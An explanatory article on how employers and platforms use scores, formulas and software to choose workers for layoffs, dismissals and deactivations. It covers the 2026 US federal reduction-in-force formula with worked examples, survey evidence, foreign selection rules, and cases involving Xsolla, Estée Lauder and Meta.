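# Algorithmic selection of workers for layoffs and automated termination

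## How software comes to decide who loses a job

Algorithmic selection for layoffs and termination means using scores, rankings or automatic thresholds to decide, or help decide, who loses work. Employers do it in mass layoffs and when they fire individuals. Gig platforms, which hand out jobs such as deliveries or translations through an app or website, do it when they close a worker's account. The practice is part of algorithmic management, a term researchers have used since 2015 for software taking over some of a manager's work, such as setting shifts, handing out tasks and rating people. Much of that software is simple, and the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* notes that the tools vary widely in sophistication and need not contain any AI.

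### Layoff, dismissal, deactivation

A layoff, also called a reduction in force (RIF) in the United States, ends jobs because the employer needs fewer workers. The employer chooses whom to keep, typically by comparing everyone in a group once, and the workers who lose their jobs may have done nothing wrong. A dismissal ends one person's employment for a reason attributed to that person, such as low output or misconduct. The employer measures the worker against a standard rather than against colleagues, and software can repeat the measurement every week. A deactivation is a platform's suspension or closure of a worker's account. Platforms mostly treat their workers as self-employed, so there is often no employment to end, but the paid work still stops.

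Whether a worker is dismissed individually or laid off affects what they can do about it. *Seems a bit DOGE-y* (Kunkler, 2025), an analysis for the advocacy group EPIC, describes the rules for US federal employees. An agency that dismisses an employee who has completed probation must give advance written notice, let the employee respond with a representative, issue a written decision and allow an appeal. An agency that lays employees off must give them notice, termination benefits and an appeal, but Kunkler lists no right to respond before the decision. However, the agency may not use a layoff to remove someone for conduct or performance.

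Most private employees in the United States have no comparable protection against dismissal, and a private company may well rank its layoff pool by performance. The layoff then starts to resemble a series of dismissals for poor performance, made without hearings.

### From the pool to the appeal

The steps are much the same in all three cases. Someone defines the pool of workers, collects records on them, computes a score or checks the records against a threshold, and sets a cutoff. A person may or may not review the result. The selected workers then receive notice, and sometimes there is an appeal.

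People nearly always define the pool of workers, and in a layoff that choice can settle the outcome before any software runs. An average engineer on an excellent team ranks at the bottom of a team list but in the middle of a company-wide one. For dismissals and deactivations, the pool is everyone the rule applies to.

The software may use hire dates, appraisals, items scanned per hour, log-ins, attendance or customer ratings. People decide which of these records count and over what period, and those decisions can introduce discrimination that no one intended. A seemingly neutral measure such as yearly output falls for anyone who spent three months on medical leave, which makes it a proxy, meaning a measure that tracks a protected characteristic. In US law, a rule that is neutral on its face has a disparate impact when it does unjustified harm to a protected group, whatever the employer intended.

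Next, software either turns the records into a selection score, the number or rank that orders the workers, or checks the records against a fixed minimum. Someone chose the weights or the data from which a model derived them, and a manager can still correct a wrong record. Any such score contains some noise from causes such as a lucky quarter, a lenient supervisor or a broken scanner. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between workers, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a reliability of 0.6, two-fifths of the variation is noise.

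The cut line is the point in the ranking below which people lose their jobs. In a layoff, the budget usually determines where it falls. If a company must cut 200 of 2,000 people, the line falls below rank 1,800, and the scores of the people ranked 1,800 and 1,801 may differ by far less than the noise in those scores. A dismissal threshold, by contrast, is a standard that management sets in advance without knowing how many people will fall short of it.

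Some workers will be flagged even though they do not meet the stated ground for removal. These false positives can outnumber the correct flags even when a test sounds accurate. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 workers fall below the standard, and that a test catches 36 of them but also flags 5% of the other 960, or 48 people. More than half of the 84 workers flagged would then have been flagged wrongly.

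A reviewer can catch such mistakes if they have enough time and information, and the authority to remove a name from the list. Without those, the review is a formality. The employer also decides how much the notice discloses, which largely determines what the worker can do next. Kunkler argues that a federal worker whose notice does not mention an automated tool cannot properly respond to the decision or appeal it. Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute them and have the decision reversed. A formal right of appeal provides little contestability if the worker never sees the score.

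### Four degrees of automation

Employers differ in how much of this work they give to software. Some use it only to supply data, as when a manager checks a dashboard of sales figures before writing a layoff list by hand. Others have software rank the workers, then people decide where to set the cutoff and whether to follow it. The US federal government's published formula works roughly this way, and Kunkler describes AutoRIF, a decades-old program for federal layoffs, as designed to assist human decision-makers.

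Software can also recommend which workers to dismiss. Sataua (2026), in *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off*, reports a forecast by Michael Ioffe, who runs the software company Arist, that AI agents would soon recommend layoffs and executives would make the final call. The forecast describes the arrangement well, but it is weak evidence that this will happen, because Ioffe is a software executive predicting demand for software.

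At the highest degree of automation, software removes the worker unless someone stops it. Platforms do this through automatic deactivation, and the best-known example from ordinary employment is Amazon's warehouse productivity system. In practice, this degree differs from the other three in that the worker loses the job if the manager does nothing.

The boundary between systems that recommend terminations and systems that carry them out is less firm in practice than on paper. When a manager approves every recommendation without reading it, the system is in effect deciding who loses a job, and the software's settings will not show this.

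### Formulas, models and language-model assistants

The type of software matters, as well as how much of the decision it makes. A fixed formula adds up known quantities with known weights, such as a set number of points for each year of service. The formula can still be unfair, but any unfairness is visible. Anyone with the inputs can redo the sum, so a worker can show that the employer got a date wrong.

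A statistical model derives its weights from past data. An employer might fit one to old appraisals and use it to predict who will perform well next year. The weights may be numerous and hard to interpret, and the model will reproduce whatever bias the old appraisals contained. An auditor with access to the model can still run it on thousands of records and count the errors.

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT, writes text in reply to a request. A manager can paste in ten appraisals and ask who should be laid off, without giving any criteria. The answer can change with the wording of the request, and the reasons the assistant gives are also generated text rather than a record of how it reached the answer. Kunkler recounts press reports from early 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, planned to feed federal workers'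 emailed accounts of how they spent their time into a language model to judge whether each worker was necessary. Kunkler adds that it was unclear whether AI played any part in the layoffs.

### Jobs cut because of AI are a different matter

Public argument about AI and layoffs mostly concerns jobs that disappear because software can do the work. An example is *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), in which the trade magazine Human Resources Director doubts that labour data support the employers' explanation. The figure is based on the reasons employers gave for cutting jobs, while the only question here is how they chose whom to lay off. A company that replaces a department with software can still choose by seniority, and a company that cuts jobs after losing a big customer can use a model to choose. A lawsuit alleges that Meta used activity data to choose people for a layoff, which is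 a claim about selection regardless of Meta's reasons for the layoff.

Workers often cannot tell whether software picked them for a layoff or took over their tasks. O'Bannon (2026), in *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, reports that most of the people surveyed had never heard from their employer whether AI played a role. That phrase could mean either, and the grounds for a challenge would differ.

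### How common it is

The surveys on this subject do not count layoffs or dismissals decided by software. The closest figures come from polls of American managers, which were paid for by companies that sell résumé services.

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* is based on a June 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers, conducted through the online polling platform Pollfish. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of this second group, 66% used it to determine layoffs and 64% to determine terminations, so roughly 40% of all the managers polled used AI to determine layoffs. About 21% of the managers who used AI on their teams let it decide without human input often or all the time. ChatGPT was the most common tool.

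There are good reasons to be wary of that 40%. The write-up describes no random sample, and respondents needed a degree and a household income of at least $75,000. "Use AI to determine layoffs" could cover anything from tidying up a memo to asking whom to lay off. The law firm Proskauer's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* introduces the results with "if a recent survey is to be believed", and notes that managers may be using AI this way without their employers realising. If so, some of the 40% may be managers using private chatbot accounts, which is very different from a company using a layoff system.

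A second Pollfish poll, commissioned by ResumeTemplates.com in July 2026 and published as *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, polled only 1,000 managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff, at companies with more than 500 employees. Its 59% is a share of that group, not of all managers, so the fair comparison is with Resume Builder's 66%. That comparison shows no sign of growth over the year, though the second poll covered larger companies and asked different questions.

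In the 2026 poll, 43% had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review, while 91% said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a manager cannot disagree with a recommendation that nobody reads. Among managers very confident in the tool, 80% let it run unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 3% of those with no confidence in it. Of the managers who used AI for layoffs, 31% had it weigh sick days or medical leave and 14% had it weigh age.

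MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports another Pollfish survey, of 1,000 US human resources employees in March 2026. Only 26% said they do not use AI in layoff decisions. That answer was an option in a question about whether AI is fair in layoffs, so many of the other 74% were probably giving an opinion about AI rather than describing their own firm. Just 52% of respondents used AI for workforce planning of any kind, including restructuring.

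Human resources departments report much less use of AI than managers do. SHRM, the US association for the profession, polled its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found AI in use in 39% of HR functions, mostly for recruiting, and labour and employee relations was among the areas that used it least. The panel is not a random sample either, SHRM did not weight the answers, and its report gives the number of respondents as both 1,908 and 1,722. Still, one would expect this gap between HR staff and managers if much of the use is informal.

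European figures rest on better samples and less pointed questions. For the European Commission's AIM-WORK survey, interviewers phoned random mobile numbers in all 27 EU states in late 2024 and early 2025 and reached 70,316 people. They asked about "automatic" systems that do a manager's job with little or no human input. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) reports that such systems rank 12% of workers against their colleagues. For 7% of workers, ranging from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain, a low score could automatically cancel or suspend their shifts. The 7% figure is the closest there is to a sound estimate of automatic loss of work in ordinary jobs, but it covers shifts rather than contracts. Workers can also report only what they see, so the survey would miss a score that a head office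 computes once for a layoff.

Surveys that ask about a broader range of tools report higher adoption. OECD researchers surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and found that 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan used at least one of 15 tools, including software that records working time. The list did not include tools for dismissing workers. The closest item, tools that sanction poor performance, was used by 14% of firms across the six countries.

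EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, collected estimates of algorithmic management in the EU that range from 14.5% of firms to 51.3% of workers, depending on who was surveyed and how the question was worded. EPRS cites a figure of 42.3% of workers from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, while Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports from the same survey that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates the tasks of 18% and sets the hours of 10%.

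Automatic removal is a more routine part of platform work. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that 20–27% of online platform workers use platforms that immediately suspend or terminate people whose work falls below a performance threshold, while more than 40% get warnings first. The full study, *Online platform work in the European Union*, used a convenience sample of 3,830 respondents in 15 countries, chosen to compare working conditions and not to measure prevalence. All of them worked entirely online, for instance as software developers, teachers or translators, so the figures exclude the drivers and couriers whose deactivations get most of the attention.

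## Layoffs ranked by a published formula

The US federal government publishes the formula it uses to choose whom to lay off, so an employee can check the result against the numbers in the layoff notice. Hardly anyone in a private company can do this.

Since 1944, Congress has required federal layoff rules to give "due effect" to four factors: the type of appointment an employee holds (called tenure), veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings. It left most of the weighting to the government's personnel agency, now the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). For decades, tenure came first. OPM's *Reduction in Force* (2026), a final rule published on 3 August, put performance ratings first. The rule governs every layoff notice that agencies have sent since 2 September 2026.

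### From the organisation chart to the register

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, explained the procedure to agencies in a memorandum, *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (2026). The agency first defines a competitive area, the part of the organisation within which employees compete to stay. The area can be any unit or combination of units on the official organisation chart, provided it is clearly distinct from the others, or a place such as a county or a national park. An agency that creates or materially changes an area less than 90 days before sending notices needs OPM's approval and must give a genuine organisational reason.

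Within the area, the agency groups interchangeable jobs into competitive levels. Jobs in one level generally have the same grade, classification, work schedule, qualification requirements and duties. The agency bases the levels on official position descriptions and ignores employees' individual abilities.

For each level, the agency then draws up two retention registers, which are ranked lists it uses to decide whom to lay off. One covers the competitive service, meaning ordinary civil-service jobs filled through open competition, and the other covers the excepted service, which has its own hiring rules. People on one register never compete with people on the other. Neither register includes employees in an initial probationary or trial period, those on temporary appointments of a year or less, or non-career appointees under the categories called Schedules C and G. The agency may keep any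 of these employees while it lays off a ranked employee, or let them go without ranking them.

The selection score starts with the employee's three most recent annual ratings from the past four years. Each Level 5 rating (Outstanding) earns 7 points, each Level 4 earns 5, each Level 3 (Fully Successful) earns 3, and Levels 2 and 1 earn nothing. If one rating is missing, the agency uses the average of the other two in its place. If two are missing, it triples the one that exists. An employee with no ratings gets the most common rating under the same appraisal scheme.

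The agency then adds 5 points for a veteran with a service-connected disability of 30% or more, 3 for anyone else with veterans' preference, and 0 for everyone else. It ranks employees by the total. If totals are equal, it puts tenure subgroup I, broadly career employees who have finished probation, ahead of subgroup II, which includes newer "career-conditional" employees. If employees are still tied, the one with the earlier service date ranks higher. If the dates also match, the agency may pick any of the tied employees.

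Three ratings of Level 3 or better can add up to only seven totals, the odd numbers from 9 to 21, so many people in a competitive level of 50 will share a score. Length of service will still decide some of these ties, even though the new rule ranks it last.

The agency releases people from the bottom of the register. A released employee in the competitive service with a current rating of at least Level 2 may have a right to another job in the same competitive area. That job must be held by someone lower in the ranking, have the same type of work schedule, and be no more than three grades lower, or five for a veteran with a disability of 30% or more. The employee must also be qualified for the job, which the agency generally has to test with an assessment based on it. As a result, someone whose position was not being cut can lose it to a higher-ranked colleague.

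Employees normally get 60 days' written notice. The notice lists their competitive area and level, veterans' category, service date, three ratings and relative standing. They and their representatives may inspect the complete register, including names, within the limits of privacy and freedom-of-information law. Colleagues who received no notice do not have this right under the layoff rule.

The published formula still leaves agencies a good deal of choice. An agency may keep a lower-ranked employee if nobody else could take over their duties within 90 days without undue disruption. If it will abolish every position in a competitive area within 180 days, it does not have to build a register for that area, and nobody there has a right to another job in it. Kupor's guidance forbids agencies to manipulate boundaries to target employees, but an agency with a defensible reason to draw a small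 area and close it entirely does not have to rank anyone.

### The same four people under two rules

Kupor's memorandum includes an example register of four invented employees. Rivera has ratings of 5, 5 and 4, which earn 7 + 7 + 5 = 19 points, and no veterans' preference. Singh and Morgan each have ratings of 5, 4 and 3, for 15 points, plus 3 as veterans. Taylor has ratings of 4, 4 and 3, for 13 points, plus 5 as a disabled veteran. Rivera ranks first with 19 points, and the other three tie at 18. Singh and Morgan rank ahead of Taylor because they are in subgroup I, and Singh ranks ahead of Morgan because of an earlier service date. Taylor is therefore last on the register and would be laid off if the agency cut one job.

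OPM's *Reductions in Force (RIF)* sets out the earlier rule, which would have ranked them differently. It sorted employees by tenure group, then by veterans' status, then by service date. Ratings moved the service date back. Each Level 5 counted as 20 years, each Level 4 as 16 and each Level 3 as 12, and the adjustment was the average of the three ratings' values, rounded up. Rivera's average is (20 + 20 + 16) ÷ 3 = 18.7, which rounds up to 19 years, so a service date of 2 April 2018 becomes 2 April 1999. Singh and Morgan each gain 16 years and Taylor gains 15.

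| Employee | Ratings | Veterans' points | Total, 2026 rule | Rank, 2026 rule | Group, earlier rule | Adjusted service date | Rank, earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera | 5, 5, 4 | 0 | 19 | 1 | I, no preference | 2 April 1999 | 3 |
| Singh | 5, 4, 3 | 3 | 18 | 2 | I, veteran | 15 August 1997 | 1 |
| Morgan | 5, 4, 3 | 3 | 18 | 3 | I, veteran | 27 January 2004 | 2 |
| Taylor | 4, 4, 3 | 5 | 18 | 4 | II, disabled veteran | 10 July 2008 | 4 |

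Rivera would have been third under the earlier rule. Rivera's adjusted date is almost five years earlier than Morgan's, but that rule would have put Morgan ahead for being a veteran, without comparing their dates. Taylor comes last under both rules. Under the earlier one, the type of appointment outweighed even a disabled veteran's preference.

The new rule looks worse in a longer version of the example, which adds two people. Nguyen, a veteran in subgroup II with a service date in November 2023, has three ratings of 4 and a total of 18. Owens, a career employee with a service date in 2016 and no veterans' preference, has ratings of 5, 5 and 3 and a total of 17. Owens has the second-best ratings and the second-longest service of the six, but is the first to be laid off. Under the earlier rule, Owens would have ranked third, just ahead of Rivera, and Nguyen would have been laid off first.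 The reform removed the protection that Owens had from career status and seniority, and Owens's ratings were not quite high enough to make up for other people's veterans' points.

### Arguments over putting performance first

In the March proposal that led to the rule, OPM (2026) argued that under the old order, agencies could lose strong performers while keeping weaker colleagues who had served longer. It also argued that the procedure was so complex that it slowed reorganisations and made mistakes more likely. OPM cited the Department of Defense, which Congress told in 2015 to base layoffs primarily on performance. Congress dropped that requirement in 2021, but the department kept the system. OPM reports that the department believes this supports readiness and a high-performing workforce. The department has experience with the system, but its opinion would be stronger evidence with figures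 on who stayed and how they performed afterwards.

Some outsiders agreed with the principle. *OPM's proposed reduction in force rule*, from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on improving government, calls the use of the last three ratings a welcome change. But the Partnership had serious questions about how the rule would work alongside OPM's changes to appraisals and appeals.

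The unions think the rule will hide political firings. Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Floats Scrapping Seniority Shield for Federal Layoffs* that the rule would ease "politically motivated layoffs dressed up as 'performance-based' decisions". Jacqueline Simon, AFGE's policy director, predicted in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workers Get Tougher Reviews, Fewer Job Protections* that officials would use performance to justify firing people who defied the president. A comment published by Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, argued that Congress had required objective procedures to restrain favouritism and pretext.

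These are predictions about how officials will behave, and Kupor states in the guidance that the rule authorises no retaliatory, pretextual or politically motivated layoffs. The unions' argument about the inputs is stronger. A supervisor cannot easily change a service date or a disability rating, but a performance rating is the supervisor's own noisy judgement. A harsh rating can now move someone anywhere on the register, whereas under the earlier rule it could only move them within a group of colleagues with the same type of appointment and veterans' status.

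OPM has also gained more control over the ratings. *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate* (Kupor, 2026) announced that OPM would lift its ban on forced distributions from 6 August. Under a forced distribution, only a set share of staff can receive each rating. OPM can now require a standard distribution across agencies. A supervisor with six outstanding employees and room for four top ratings would have to mark two of them down, and each of those two would lose two points a year, or six over three years.

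The formula's treatment of veterans also raises a legal question. According to OPM's summary, the statute entitles veterans to retention preference over other competing employees unless their work is unacceptable. OPM maintains that a few extra points satisfy this requirement. But Rivera, who is not a veteran, outranks three people who have the preference, and a veteran laid off after being ranked below a non-veteran could readily argue that the formula violates the statute.

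### AutoRIF and the Workforce Reshaping Tool

The calculation is easy for four people but much harder for a department of thousands, where each released employee may displace someone else, who may in turn displace a third. The Pentagon originally developed AutoRIF to do this work, but The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts*, drawing on Reuters, reported in 2025 that the software had received very little recent use. Human resources staff ran most federal layoffs from spreadsheets of seniority, veteran status and performance.

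In February 2025, WIRED reported that engineers from DOGE were editing AutoRIF's code in OPM's systems. The New Republic's summary of that report named one of them as Riccardo Biasini, a former Tesla engineer, and quoted a former government HR employee who said OPM guidance still required staff to confirm all the data manually. By May, according to the Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government to Use Software for Rapid Layoffs, 260K Already Gone* (2025), OPM developers working under DOGE's direction had finished a web version that produced layoff targets far more quickly. Three anonymous sources said it was now called the Workforce Reshaping Tool.

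OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025), dated 30 April, describes the tool. An HR officer uploads a file of employee records, takes them through each round of competition and downloads the registers. The records stay in the officer's browser, and OPM receives no copy unless it is running the layoff. The file contains fields such as job title, grade, type of appointment, veterans' preference, service date and ratings, but no emails, log-ins or other activity data. OPM states that the tool applies a fixed set of rules that match the regulation and does not use AI to look for predictive patterns.

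That answers only part of the question about AI. When Kunkler wrote in March 2025, it was unclear how the engineers had changed AutoRIF. OPM's assessment does not describe those changes, because it treats the Workforce Reshaping Tool as a new system. OPM's *Reductions in Force*, a page advertising its services to other agencies, lists help with both programs, so the new tool may not be just AutoRIF renamed. The assessment also predates the 2026 formula and describes the tool as it worked under the earlier rule.

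AI would add little to the ranking itself, because the rule determines the order once the records are entered. It could have more influence earlier, if officials used it to decide which offices to close or supervisors used it to write appraisals. An assessment of the ranking tool would not reveal either use, and it is not publicly known whether either occurred in the 2025 layoffs.

The software had a limited role in the 2025 cuts. By OPM's count, about 317,000 employees left the government that year, more than 92.5% of them through voluntary programmes and resignations, and only a very small share through layoffs.

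### What one wrong rating costs

OPM acknowledges that inaccurate records would produce inaccurate results, but it leaves most of the checking to agencies. Users promise that their agency has reasonably verified the data. The ranking program checks that each entry has the right format, but that check doesn't catch a rating of 3 typed in place of a 5.

Under the 2026 rule, the slip removes four points, one more than ordinary veterans' preference adds. Rivera would drop from 19 points to 15, and from first of the four to last. Even a smaller mistake, such as recording one of Rivera's 5s as a 4, would put Rivera last, with 17 points.

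Under the earlier rule, recording a 5 as a 3 would have cut Rivera's credit from 19 years to 16 but left Rivera third, because a rating could not move anyone past people in a different tenure or veterans' subgroup. Errors still mattered within a subgroup, where three years of credit could decide who stayed. Putting performance first removes the limit on how far a rating can move someone, so each rating has more influence over the result and the agency has more reason to check it.

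An employee has a fair chance of catching such a slip, because the notice lists the ratings. The agency must correct any error it discovers and adjust the layoff to match. It is much harder to challenge a 3 that the supervisor did give but should not have, because the formula uses the official rating as it stands and the layoff appeal is about whether the agency followed the law and the rules.

Until September 2026, those appeals went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency with its own administrative judges. Under OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026), OPM itself decides appeals against all notices sent since 2 September. The process is based on written records, which the employing agency must produce in full. OPM expects this to be quicker, cheaper and more consistent. Employees generally have 30 days from the date the layoff takes effect to appeal, although many unionised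 employees must use a grievance procedure instead.

FEDmanager's *OPM Releases New Guidance* reports doubts about whether OPM has the capacity and independence for the job, given that its workforce has shrunk by about 30% since the start of the administration. The doubt about independence seems well founded, because OPM wrote the formula, approves late changes to competitive areas, supplies the software and, for a fee, prepares registers for other agencies. An employee who disputes a register may now be appealing to the organisation that prepared it.

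### Jackson v. Kennedy

The largest public dispute over faulty layoff records arose under the earlier rule. On 27 March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would cut about 10,000 full-time employees, and it sent the notices on 1 April. Seven former employees sued in June under the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people claim damages when an agency uses inaccurate records to make an adverse decision about them.

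According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's January 2026 opinion in *Jackson v. Kennedy*, all seven plaintiffs allege that their notices showed lower performance ratings than they had received, and five allege wrong or incomplete competitive areas. The plaintiffs also allege that HHS knew of systemic errors in its records before it sent the notices. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary says the plaintiffs suggest three causes, which are poor record-keeping, computer systems that did not communicate, and leaders who were willing to make mistakes and reinstate people afterwards.

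The plaintiffs say the errors led to their layoffs in two ways. They claim that wrong ratings made whole offices look weak, and so more likely to be eliminated, and also lowered individual employees' standing in the retention registers. The second explanation works only if someone in the competitive area kept their job. Where HHS closed an entire area, correcting one person's rating would have saved nobody, so a plaintiff from that area would need the first explanation, which depends on what officials considered when they chose the offices.

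To win damages, the plaintiffs must prove that the records were inaccurate, that the inaccuracy caused the adverse decision, and that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. The allegation that HHS knew about the errors matters because a clerical mistake would not be enough.

On 22 January 2026 Judge Beryl Howell granted part of the government's motion to dismiss, removing the officials named as defendants, but let the Privacy Act case proceed against the agencies. A judge deciding such a motion has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that any rating was wrong. The government filed its answer in February, and in March two of the seven plaintiffs withdrew their claims but kept the right to bring them again.

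The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November 2026. Under the timetable set in March, both sides had until 30 November to finish written arguments on whether the suit can cover everyone whose notice conflicted with official records. Motions that could decide the case without a trial are due in March 2027.

### Germany, the Netherlands and Britain

Under Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act, employers must choose whom to lay off through a "social selection", which compares employees in interchangeable jobs on length of service, age, dependants they have to support, and severe disability. Many employers give points for these criteria, such as a set number for each year of service and each child, and lay off the people with the fewest points. If the employer has agreed the weights with its works council or a union, a labour court will reject them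 only for gross error.

The German rule protects the workers who would probably be hurt most by losing their jobs. Performance earns no points, but the employer may leave out of the comparison anyone whose knowledge, skills or performance it has a legitimate interest in keeping. An employer that uses this exception broadly can override much of the points ranking.

Dutch employers sort staff in interchangeable jobs into five age bands: 15 to 24, 25 to 34, 35 to 44, 45 to 54, and 55 and over. They spread the layoffs across the bands in proportion to the number of people in each, and within a band the most recent hire goes first. If 20 people do the same job, four in each band, and the employer cuts five posts, each band loses one person. The rule keeps the age mix of the workforce roughly the same, whereas a plain last-in, first-out rule would mainly affect younger workers. It takes no account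 of dependants, and an excellent recent hire has little protection unless the employer can show that the person is indispensable. The employer normally needs permission from the UWV, a public agency that checks the selection.

Neither method could rank OPM's four employees, because the register shows no ages or dependants. But both rely mostly on facts that a worker can prove with a document, such as a birth certificate or an employment contract, so a worker can show that the employer has a date wrong.

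British law sets no formula. The employer chooses a pool of workers to select from and, usually, a scoring matrix in which managers mark each person on criteria such as skills, performance, disciplinary record and attendance. An employment tribunal asks whether a reasonable employer could have acted that way, and is generally reluctant to rescore the workers itself. A matrix lets the employer keep the people it values most. Long service and family circumstances count only if the employer includes them, and attendance scores can penalise disabled or pregnant workers unless the employer leaves out absences related to disability or pregnancy.

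The 2026 American rule moved closer to the British approach by making a manager's opinion the main factor in the ranking. The main differences are that a US agency cannot choose its own weights and that the employee can see everyone's scores.

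## Company layoffs chosen from activity data and performance scores

Private companies rarely reveal how they choose people for layoffs, so outsiders rely on leaked emails, court papers and the suspicions of those who lost their jobs. The best evidence that software chose whom to lay off comes from Xsolla, a video game payments company, because its chief executive told the workers so in writing.

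### Xsolla

In early August 2021 Aleksandr Agapitov, Xsolla's founder, emailed about 150 employees whom the company was dismissing, most of them in the Russian city of Perm. According to the translation in Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021), he wrote that "my big data team" had analysed their activity in Jira (which tracks tasks), Confluence (an internal wiki), Gmail, chats, documents and dashboards, and had tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive". WN Hub's *Xsolla laid off about 150 employees* reports that the company confirmed the dismissals and the email. The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* reports 147 dismissals from a staff of roughly 500.

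Agapitov, who made the decision, admitted that the names came from activity records. He credited a team of people with the tagging. The Bell and others called the system AI, but his email would fit a trained model or a spreadsheet that added up clicks equally well.

Agapitov told the news site Meduza that Xsolla had introduced the rating in early 2021 and scored employees on a 100-point scale, according to Game World Observer. The Bell reports that the people selected had contributed less to internal platforms and meetings and spent less time in their Gmail accounts. At an online press conference, Agapitov said the analysis ignored time spent in git, where programmers store and share code, and in the IDE, where they write it, according to WN Hub's *Xsolla attributed the layoffs to a slowdown in growth*. A programmer who coded all day and answered few messages could therefore have appeared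 absent.

The staff had no chance to point this out. According to Game World Observer, a former employee anonymously told the Russian gaming site DTF that workers knew nothing of their ratings and that only Agapitov and a few top executives could open several of the activity dashboards. This is one person's account, but The Bell also describes the staff as unaware of the system.

Agapitov said growth had fallen below his target of 40% a year, so Xsolla decided to cut its wage bill by 10% and picked the people with the lowest scores. The 147 people were about 29% of the staff, so laying them off would cut the wage bill by 10% only if they earned roughly a third of the average wage. This is possible, since the cuts fell mainly on rank-and-file employees in Perm, where Xsolla pays far less than in the United States. The financial reason makes this a layoff, but the email accused every recipient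 of not always being at work when working remotely, which is a ground for dismissal.

Agapitov told Forbes Russia that 60 people on the list might stay after discussions with their managers, according to Game World Observer, and PocketGamer.biz's *Xsolla lays off 150 staff members, CEO tweet sparks further outrage* cites the same interview. If all 60 stayed, the company reversed about 40% of the data team's choices, a strikingly large share for a list that the chief executive had already sent out as final. That figure would not be an error rate, because a manager may keep a weak employee who is hard to replace or fail to save a good one.

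At least one programmer went to court. Game World Observer's *Former Xsolla programmer sues CEO Aleksandr Agapitov* (2021) reports that the programmer filed a claim in Perm for reinstatement, lost salary and one million roubles (about $13,500) in moral damages. The programmer's employment had ended on 13 August, ten days after the email leaked. According to App2Top's *Media*, the programmer also asked the court to bring in Forbes and Meduza as third parties. The outcome is unclear, so the evidence on Xsolla's ratings remains Agapitov's account rather than a court's finding.

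### Estée Lauder's video interviews

In 2020, three make-up artists in Britain lost their jobs at MAC, a cosmetics brand owned by Estée Lauder. The company had made them reapply for their positions. The process included a video interview recorded on a platform from the recruitment firm HireVue, and software scored their answers. The women challenged the redundancies, and Estée Lauder settled out of court.

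The assessment used both the interview score and records of how the women had performed at work. It is fairly clear that software helped to choose who was laid off, but much less clear that a different interview score would have saved anyone's job. An employment tribunal could have asked for the weight given to each part and the marks of the artists who stayed, but the settlement meant that none did. A company may settle a claim it thinks it would win, to save money or avoid publicity.

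The case also differs from Xsolla's in what the software measured. Xsolla's data team used records of ordinary work collected over months, whereas the software in this case assessed a single video interview. A make-up artist may be excellent with customers but poor at talking to a webcam. The women did at least know that they were being tested.

### What the Meta plaintiffs allege

On 20 May 2026 Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of them sued the company under pseudonyms in a federal court in California on 13 July. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* describes the case, *Does 1-26 v. Meta*, as apparently the first suit against a major US technology company over the use of AI in layoffs.

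The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a "constellation" of internal systems to score and rank employees and select them for the layoff list. They say Meta never paused these systems for people on leave. Their central argument is that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave, and that disability can also lower them (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*).

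| Alleged input | What it records | Effect of time away |
|---|---|---|
| Activity monitoring | Keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content, browsing, messages and emails on company devices | No activity during leave |
| AI token dashboards | How much text an employee exchanges with AI tools | No tokens during leave |
| Adoption labels | How far an employee has taken up AI tools | Slower progress to a higher label |
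| Assisted performance ranking | Output and ratings, compared across colleagues with help from algorithms | Less output to compare |

The labels included "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled", according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). The law firm Holland & Hart reports in *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* that one plaintiff alleges her adoption score fell after she took leave because the system counted her absence as a gap.

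Even without the problem of leave, AI use is a strange basis for a layoff. Tokens are the small chunks of text that language models process, so a token count measures how much someone used the tools, not what they achieved. An engineer who leaves an agent running all night on a hopeless task will use far more tokens than a colleague who solves the problem with one good request. Employees who know the company counts tokens can also easily inflate their count.

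The complaint also names Metamate, Meta's internal chatbot, and "second brain" agents, which employees trained on their own messages and documents. The plaintiffs will need to show what someone asked the chatbot to do, because a chatbot is not in itself a scoring system.

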